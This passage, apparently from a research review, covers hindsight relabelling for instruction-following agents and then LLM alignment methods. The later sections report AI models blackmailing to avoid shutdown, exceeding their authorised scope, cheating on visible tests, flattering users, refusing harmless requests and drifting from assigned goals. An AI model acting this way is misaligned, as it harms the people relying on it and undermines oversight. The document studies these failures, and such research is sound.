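Relabelling might help with new goals in two ways. The relabelled episode teaches the agent about "blue" and "key", which it may later combine with other words, as in "go to the blue ball". Like the counterfactual labels described earlier, relabelling also pairs similar scenes with different instructions and actions, so using the words helps the policy choose the right action.

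### Finding a true description

If an episode ends in a state that does not fulfil the agent's goal, the trainer looks for another goal that the state does fulfil. The learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions that the agent chose while pursuing the original goal.

Relabelling comes from hindsight experience replay, introduced in 2017 for goals such as positions. Any position that a robot reaches can serve as its new goal. When goals are in words, a person, a program or a trained model has to describe what happened. Several descriptions may be true of the same state, such as "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow", an example from *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023).

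In *ACTRCE*, the describer is a program that reads the game's state. When the agent reaches an object, the program gives it a reward of 1 for an instruction that fits that object and a reward of 0 for an instruction that fits only a different object. In a 3D room with seven objects, agents given sentences succeeded about 8% of the time without relabelling and 80% with it. Agents given one-hot codes instead of sentences also reached 80% with relabelling. So for familiar, simple goals, the gain came from relabelling rather than from language.

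Sentences worked better when the agent had to visit two objects, as in "Go to the red torch and Go to the pillar". The figures below are averages of two training runs.

| Agent | Training instructions | Held-out instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences, no relabelling | 11.5% | 7% |
| One-hot codes, relabelling | 24% | – |
| Sentences, relabelling | 97% | 83% |

The 83% is good evidence that relabelled experience can help agents follow instructions that combine familiar words in new ways. The agents with pretrained sentence embeddings succeeded 66% of the time in the simpler task when an unseen synonym replaced one word of each training instruction.

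The agents learned about as well when the program described outcomes only during the first 1% of training. Descriptions of unwanted outcomes also helped. In a grid with coloured goals and pools of lava, the program could label a fatal episode "Reach red lava" and count it as a success. With six pools, agents trained on such labels reached 80%, compared with 63% for agents that received positive labels only for wanted outcomes. Learning to reach lava evidently helps an agent learn to reach goals, but it also teaches the agent to enter lava when instructed.

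### Learning to describe from successes

Most environments have no program that can describe every outcome. Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019), in *HIGhER*, therefore trained a network to generate the descriptions, using only the agent's own successes. If the agent receives "Fetch a tiny light blue ball" and earns the reward, the instruction must be true of the final state, so the instruction and state become a training example for the network. After a failure, the network generates a new instruction from the final state.

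Experiments with the method used a room in BabyAI's grid world containing ten objects, each with a type, colour, shade and size. Until the agent had collected 1,000 successes, it trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and did little better than chance. Training then began to use the labeller, although it described only about 18% of held-out examples correctly. The agent's success rate began to rise almost at once. More successes gave the labeller more examples, and better labels helped the agent. After 5 million steps, the labeller's accuracy was 78%.

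Without relabelling, the agent succeeded only about 10% of the time after 5 million steps. With perfect labels from a program it quickly reached 40%, and with learned labels it eventually did nearly as well. The final result was the same whether the labeller started immediately or waited for 2,000 successes.

Cideron and colleagues tested how accurate the labels must be by taking perfect labels and changing each attribute with a fixed probability. At a probability of 0.5, only about 6% of the labels (0.5⁴) are entirely correct, but the agent still performed 80% as well as with perfect labels. Even at 0.8, the agent did better with relabelling than without it. This is partly because 1.7 attributes were enough, on average, to identify the target. Random errors also tend to cancel out, as long as "blue" remains the most common colour word for blue objects.

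This tolerance is harder to interpret because the text describes relabelled episodes as successes, but the pseudocode recalculates the reward for the new instruction. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, many wrong labels would have received no reward, so the agent could not have learned from them that a blue ball is green.

Cideron and colleagues also tried giving the agent a reward of 0.25 for each attribute that its chosen object shared with the instruction. This worked about as well as perfect relabelling at first, even though partial rewards had badly misled the agents in Montezuma's Revenge. The difference may be that picking up any object ended the episode here, so the agent could not keep collecting rewards for a partial match.

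There is less evidence on new goals. Cideron and colleagues held out 60 of the 300 possible descriptions, and the labeller produced some of these correctly, which shows it had learned to combine attributes. But they report the policy's results as learning curves, with no separate score for unseen instructions. The labeller is also given one final state at a time, so it can't produce instructions such as "do not pick the red ball" or "pick the red ball or the blue key".

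### Human instructions in real buildings

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2021) used human-written instructions averaging 29 words. The agent moved between panoramic photographs of real buildings and succeeded if it stopped within three metres of the right place. It learned a reward function from demonstrations because it had no true reward to learn from.

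People describe the same route in different ways. To imitate this, the labeller draws a random vector z before it writes the instruction G for a route τ:

z ~ N(μ(τ), σ²(τ)),  G = f(z, τ).

A different z can give a different sentence for the same route. Training maximises

E[log p(G | z, τ)] − KL(q(z | τ, G) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards the network for reproducing the human instruction. The second penalises it if q, the distribution of z inferred using the instruction, is far from the distribution of z based on the route alone.

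Zhou and Small used the labeller in three ways. First, it wrote two extra instructions for every demonstrated route. Second, it described the agent's own routes, and the reward function learned to treat each route as correct for its description. Third, the agent practised following these descriptions as new instructions. All the test instructions below were new.

| Method | Familiar buildings | New buildings |
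|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 44.5% | 30.0% |
| Learned reward, no relabelling | 44.9% | 30.8% |
| Learned reward, relabelling for the policy only | 46.4% | 30.6% |
| All three uses of the labeller | 53.0% | 35.7% |
| The same, with practice in the new buildings | – | 49.1% |

The three uses together gave a modest gain of about five percentage points in new buildings. Relabelling the policy's experience alone achieved almost nothing, because the learned reward did not generalise well to the relabelled instructions. In *ACTRCE*, by contrast, a program supplied the correct reward with each label.

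The much larger gain came from practice in the new buildings. First, a policy that ignored instructions walked 15,000 routes through them. The labeller then described the routes, and the agent trained on the routes and descriptions as if they were demonstrations. Nobody had to write an instruction or show a route there. However, the agent had by then spent a further million steps in those buildings, so the 49.1% measures how well it follows new instructions in places it has explored.

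When Zhou and Small used the agent's relabelled routes only as positive examples for the reward function, success in familiar buildings fell to 42.7%. The labeller's sentences then appeared only in positive examples, so the reward function learned to recognise them and gave them high rewards whatever the agent did. Adding the labeller's sentences to the demonstrations, so that they also occurred in negative examples, raised success to 50.4%.

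### Inventing goals the agent has never reached

Relabelling can describe only what has already happened. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) let an agent imagine new goals by recombining the descriptions it had received. The agent, IMAGINE, moves around a flat world containing animals, plants, furniture, food and water, and chooses its own goals. After each episode, a program describes what the agent achieved. The agent learns a reward function from these descriptions and uses it to relabel old experience.

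The agent invents goals by looking for sentences that differ by one word. From "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" it infers that "grasp" and "grow" are interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", set this as a goal and reward itself for achieving it. The method produced 136 sentences, including 56 of the 64 test goals. Others were impossible ("grow red lamp") or nonsense ("grow blue red thing").

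Invented goals raised average success on the test goals from 51% to 76%. The results depended heavily on what was new.

| What was new | Example | Test goals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour with an object | "grasp red tree" | 4 | Good without practice |
| Verb with a category | "grasp any animal" | 4 | Good without practice |
| Verb with an object | "grasp any fly" | 4 | Good without practice |
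| Verb with a different method | "grow any plant" | 44 | At most about half without practice, better with it |
| Unknown word | "grasp any flower" | 8 | Failed |

Plants account for 44 of the 64 goals, so the average mostly reflects them. Animals in this world grow if the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only if it brings water. Agents that had only heard about growing animals brought plants food half of the time, a sensible guess that language alone could not correct. The learned reward function could already detect when a plant had grown. Once the agent used language to set itself the goal of growing plants, it received a reward only when it brought water, and it gradually switched to water through trial and error.

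The word "flower" never occurred in the descriptions, so the agent could not invent goals containing it or judge whether it had achieved them. The new word also seemed to disturb the agent's behaviour.

Random strings of familiar words gave no significant improvement, so the invented goals had to make some sense. When Colas and colleagues removed half of the invented goals, practice on the rest also improved performance on similar goals that the agent had not invented.

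The method relied on a network that processed each object separately with the same weights. With a network that processed the whole scene at once, agents scored 17% without invented goals and 15% with them. IMAGINE also received a list of the objects and their properties instead of an image, so its success is only weak evidence that the method would work with camera images.

### Describing a robot's failures

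Researchers have looked for cheaper sources of labels for robots. *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (2022) fine-tunes CLIP on a modest number of human labels and uses it to label the remaining recordings. When a simulated robot misunderstands an instruction, *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) replaces the instruction with an expert's description of what the robot did. Röder's doctoral thesis, *Language Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Goal-Oriented Robotics* (2026), studies both a synthetic caretaker that comments on failures and a model that learns to write the labels. Röder reports that both make learning significantly more efficient, and uses a similar method to train robots to respond to corrections.

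The newest of these systems applies a large pretrained model to failures while the robot is still learning. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, start from vision-language-action models and train them with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same instruction. If R_i is the reward for attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, the attempt's advantage is

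A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ.

A small constant added to σ prevents division by zero. Training makes actions more likely if they came from attempts with a positive advantage. When all eight attempts at "put the green container in the bowl" fail, every advantage is zero, so the robot learns nothing.

Xu and colleagues give a vision-language model the video of one failed attempt and a list of the objects present. The model may reject the attempt as meaningless. Otherwise it writes an instruction that the attempt fulfilled, such as "put the tape in the bowl", and scores all eight attempts against it, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it is unsure. If two attempts succeeded and six failed, the mean score μ is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is 0.43, so the successes get an advantage of about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6.

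The robot chose its actions under the old instruction g, so training on the new instruction g′ has to correct for the difference. The exact correction multiplies the ratio π(a | o, g′) / π(a | o, g) over every step so far. Over a long attempt, this product usually shrinks to almost zero, with a median of 1.9 × 10⁻¹². Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio, which introduces some bias but keeps training stable.

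The tests used familiar LIBERO scenes with changed tasks, such as a different object to move. Relabelling matched GRPO's best performance after about 6 training steps, compared with 30 for GRPO alone. It also beat a reward for partial progress towards the original instruction. In one task, "close the microwave", the policy never succeeded at first. GRPO alone stayed at zero, while relabelling raised success to 60%, helped by labels such as "Pull the microwave door open". On a real robot arm, success with relabelling rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO alone.

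The starting policy had not learned these goals, but the robot practised each of them before the final test. The results show that relabelling makes a new goal quicker to learn. They don't show that the robot can carry out a new instruction the first time it receives it, as the *ACTRCE* agents often could.

### What a label can't fix

Relabelling helps only when a robot's attempts fail in different ways. If all eight attempts put the tape in the bowl, every reward under the new instruction is 1, so every advantage is again zero. The more consistently a robot pursues the same wrong goal, the less it can learn from relabelling. This could be a problem for the vision-language-action models that completed the old task in most trials regardless of the instruction.

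A CoinRun agent poses a more basic problem because it succeeds on the training levels. *HIGhER* relabels only failed episodes, and Xu and colleagues relabel only groups with low average reward, so neither method would relabel these successes. Hindsight relabelling was designed for agents that hardly ever succeed, not for agents that succeed in training by using a shortcut.

As with explanations, wrong labels matter most when they follow a pattern. If the red ball was in the top right corner in every success, a labeller trained on those successes may learn to write "go to the red ball" whenever the agent is in that corner. If the agent later enters that corner in a room without a red ball, the episode becomes a positive example of the wrong goal unless something checks the label. The random errors that Cideron and colleagues introduced don't test this case. A pretrained vision-language model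 is less likely to make this mistake because it can recognise that the ball is missing, but it may describe accidental movements as tasks. Xu and colleagues therefore let their model reject an attempt or answer that it is unsure. Removing either option, or the list of objects, reduced the benefit.

A true label can also be unhelpful. If an agent reaches a red ball in the top right corner, "go to the top right corner" is a correct label, but adding it gives the policy two sentences for the same destination and no evidence that they mean different things. Negative labels like those in *ACTRCE* would be useful once the ball is somewhere else, because an episode that ended in the empty corner could then count as a failure for "go to the red ball", even if the agent had been pursuing another goal.

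Relabelling might still weaken the shortcut indirectly, if the agent happens to reach red boxes and blue balls elsewhere and learns the words there. It is unknown whether this would outweigh the habit of going to the corner. In *HIGhER* and IMAGINE, the objects appeared in random places, so position was never a shortcut.

The describer also has to choose among true labels. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* prompts the model to describe one aspect of the behaviour, such as the object's kind or colour. As with written goals, this helps only if the designer has noticed that there is a distinction to make.

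## Do the findings hold for agents built on large language models?

In most of the experiments so far, the agent learned what its instruction meant from the same episodes that taught it how to act. An agent built on a large language model can already tell "get the coin" from "run to the wall" before anyone trains it on a task, so the words could favour one goal even when the training data fit both. But training may not make the agent act on what it understands. The robot policies described earlier often didn't act on the instruction, although probes could recover the newly named object from their networks.

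*Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda, asks which policy a language model tends to learn when several achieve a similar loss in training. For example, a model trained on programming exercises might learn to solve the problem or only to pass the visible tests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected that storing a goal as text would prevent such confusions, but training also shapes how the model responds to that text.

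In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The report describes a failure under written instructions but does not compare them with other ways of stating goals.

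### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns from a training example by changing the prompt and keeping the response the same. It can be used when the responses show both a useful behaviour and an unwanted one. The trainer adds an instruction to each prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour. After fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples), the model receives ordinary prompts without that instruction.

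Two groups worked on this idea at the same time in 2025 and gave their papers the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on short maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. When every training prompt came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish.", the model almost never used Spanish in testing but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect. In another experiment, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the model learned to use Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half came with the Spanish instruction, the model never used Spanish.

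In the first experiment, the added sentence was the same in every training example. A constant sentence hadn't helped InstructRL in CoinRun, but GPT-4.1 already knew what the sentence meant. The sentence could therefore determine which of two traits the model learned, even though the two always appeared together in the data.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose, for illustration, that the model would begin an answer in Spanish with probability 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. Training raises the score of the word in the training example in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. With the instruction, the push towards Spanish is therefore 0.05 instead of 0.99, about twenty times weaker, while the push towards capitals is much the same. Similarly,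 in Brown and Young's model of maze agents, preferences stop changing once they produce the rewarded choice.

A two-stage experiment supports this account. Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice." and in Spanish when told "You are Bob." Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

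In the other *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a shortcut directly by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 2 or less. The test data reversed this pattern. When the training prompts told the model to score reviews about ambiance higher, it relied on the shortcut much less at test. The best of six such instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Instructions that named a different concept, such as food or shoe size, did much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt between training and test.

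They also fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that all cheated by returning the expected answer to the one visible test. The inoculation was an instruction to write code that passed this test but failed on other inputs. With two of four such instructions, the model wrote correct solutions more often than before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating examples.

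If surprise is the explanation, instructions that draw out more of the unwanted behaviour before training should work better. Across four tests, the correlation between how much of the behaviour an instruction drew out and how well it worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. But some instructions worked even though none of them made the original Qwen 2 model cheat. This makes the effect harder to predict, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because an instruction could make a cheating answer more probable without the model writing one.

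The method is also sensitive to wording. In a task where the model learned to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well as an inoculation, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Preliminary experiments suggested that longer training can weaken the benefit. Inoculation also made two of the six models tested more likely to misbehave when asked to. Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates recorded answers.

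A more basic limit of inoculation is that someone has to know about the unwanted behaviour before training. Explanations that name the right feature have the same limit, but the explanation loss makes the agent predict a sentence about the intended feature, whereas inoculation gives the model a sentence about the unwanted behaviour.

### Training on reasons

A model that understands why an action is right might apply that reason in situations where nobody has shown it the action. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their test scenarios gave the model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The rates below are averages over three kinds of scenario.

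| Additional training | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Right actions in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Right actions with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues generated the responses with more reasoning by adding instructions about values such as honesty and transparency, then removed those instructions before training. The reasoning appeared in the visible answer because they had turned off the model's separate thinking.

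The last row is the best evidence about unfamiliar situations. In the training examples, the model only advised a user who had a dilemma, whereas in the test it faced the dilemma itself and could act through tools. A model trained on the advice also did better on a broader assessment than models trained on dilemmas close to the test.

More text alone can't explain these results, because 3 million tokens of advice did as well as 85 million tokens of the other examples. Kutasov and colleagues also found similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each training set, which equalised the number of examples but not their length. The examples with less reasoning still contained more than actions. One that the researchers reproduce analyses the situation and its dilemma at some length but gives less attention to the model's obligations.

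The misalignment rate depended heavily on the quality of the answers. In a final step, Claude compared each answer in the advice examples with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave, and rewrote the answer. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%. The rewriting may have changed the advice as well as the reasons. A cleaner test would keep each action and replace only the reasons with other text of the same length.

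*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) comes closer to separating the parts of an answer by comparing training on a statement of refusal, on the rationale for refusing, and on both. Models trained on the rationale alone were less likely than the others to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. Length doesn't explain this result, since the version with both parts presumably had the most text. But leaving out the refusal may have helped as much as including the rationale, because a model can learn to attach a stock refusal to any alarming word. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) also compares training with and without rationales, but its version with rationales also trains the model to produce more text.

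A related method uses written guidelines to prompt the reasoning. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) reports that this helped models resist unfamiliar attacks better than ordinary refusal training did, though the method didn't match the best existing methods against some attacks.

### Rules the model has only read about

Developers can also use midtraining, a stage in which they train the model on documents describing the desired behaviour before they train it on conversations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such documents can determine which goal a model learns from confounded examples.

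Their models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. One set of documents described dispatchers who followed a Charter, a list of rules that never mentioned cost. Another described dispatchers who maximised profit. A control model trained on the same amount of unrelated text. The models then trained on 8,192 assignments in which both goals led to the same choice of crew, much as the coin and the wall had coincided in CoinRun. In the test, the two goals led to different choices.

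| Assignments used for fine-tuning | Followed the Charter after reading about it | Maximised profit after reading about it |
|---|---|---|
| Both goals always agreed | 90% | 92% |
| 2% favoured the other goal | 13% | 46% |

The first row shows that text alone can determine which of two equally successful goals a model pursues. The second shows that this effect is fragile, because just 164 examples favouring the other goal outweighed 190 million tokens of midtraining. Moving the coin in 2% of the levels in CoinRun also had a large effect. Understanding language evidently doesn't stop a model from learning a different goal from a small number of informative examples.

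In ordinary conversation, the model with 2% conflicting examples described the Charter's rules correctly and expressed a preference for them over profit about as often as the model that followed them. A developer who only asked the model about its goal would have missed the difference in behaviour.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't cover. The examples in this test all followed the Charter, but a model could get every one right using only five of the Charter's seven clauses. Giving the models documents about the Charter raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma 3 27B. Some of these documents included demonstrations of the two clauses. When Baines and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with the same amount of text describing the rules, the improvement shrank in both models.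 So the content of the text mattered, not just the amount, but much of the benefit came from the demonstrations.

In a separate experiment, models read about "Python 4", a fictional programming language, and were then fine-tuned on code that used four of its unusual rules. This fine-tuning made them less likely to follow four other rules that they had only read about, at every model size tested.

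The effect of reading about the Charter also depended on the training method. It raised Gemma 4's rate of following the Charter by 34% with supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments, but by only 8% with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it often used the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it exactly, then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them.

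Most of these results come from a single training run per condition in an artificial task, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. Experiments at AI companies have also had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% using documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and such improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning. By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports little benefit from 340 million tokens of documents that described AIs behaving well and explained why they rejected the alternative.

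OpenAI's experiment controlled unusually well for the amount of text by training another model on equally many documents about AIs that behaved badly. After reasoning training, the two models had similar scores on most conversational tests, and both scored at least as high as a model trained without the documents. All three had similar average scores on agent tasks. The documents' subject may have mattered more than what they recommended. But OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so these results don't rule out a benefit when later examples reinforce the documents.

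Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a related problem from 2026. After midtraining, early versions of its Gemini 3 Flash model could name the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Training on example conversations was more effective, but it also introduced a shortcut. The examples taught the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and it began to ask even when the request was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but too few showed cases where asking was the wrong response. Later versions, trained on a more varied mixture and more carefully written documents, did better on several unfamiliar tests. Google DeepMind didn't separately test the effect of including reasons.

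Constraints don't have to be written in advance. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, learn them from examples of good and bad behaviour. The agent maximises its expected total reward subject to

E[Σ γᵗ C(s_t, a_t)] ≤ H,

where C is the learned cost of taking action a_t in situation s_t, γ is the discount factor, and H is the largest total cost allowed. In a small text-based navigation task, agents broke fewer constraints after the dangerous areas changed. Chua and colleagues also report no violations when they used the learned constraints to fine-tune a small language model. But the bad examples supplied information that rewards alone might not, and C can be an ordinary network that scores text. The results therefore don't show that expressing constraints in natural language made the difference.

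### Drifting from a stated goal

An agent can also depart from its instruction without any further training. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measures this drift over more than 100,000 tokens. It compares an agent's behaviour with a neutral baseline when the environment presents a competing goal, or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to its main one. All the agents tested drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period under adversarial pressure.

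The second kind of test matters for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that a written goal prevents an agent from mistaking a means for an end. The agent may understand the distinction at the start, but as it acts, the text it reads gradually fills with a long record of it pursuing the means. The instruction doesn't change, so inspecting it wouldn't reveal that the agent had begun to treat the means as the end.

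Newer agents seem to resist direct pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models held to this goal well under pressure to abandon it. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often adopted its behaviour and didn't return to the goal.

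The trading agents resemble the agent of Shah and colleagues that followed an expert bot through the spheres in the wrong order. The trading agents had been given a sentence that specified the right goal, yet another agent's example could still outweigh it. Records of another agent's actions are common when one model takes over another's unfinished task, so tests that never include such a record would miss this kind of failure.
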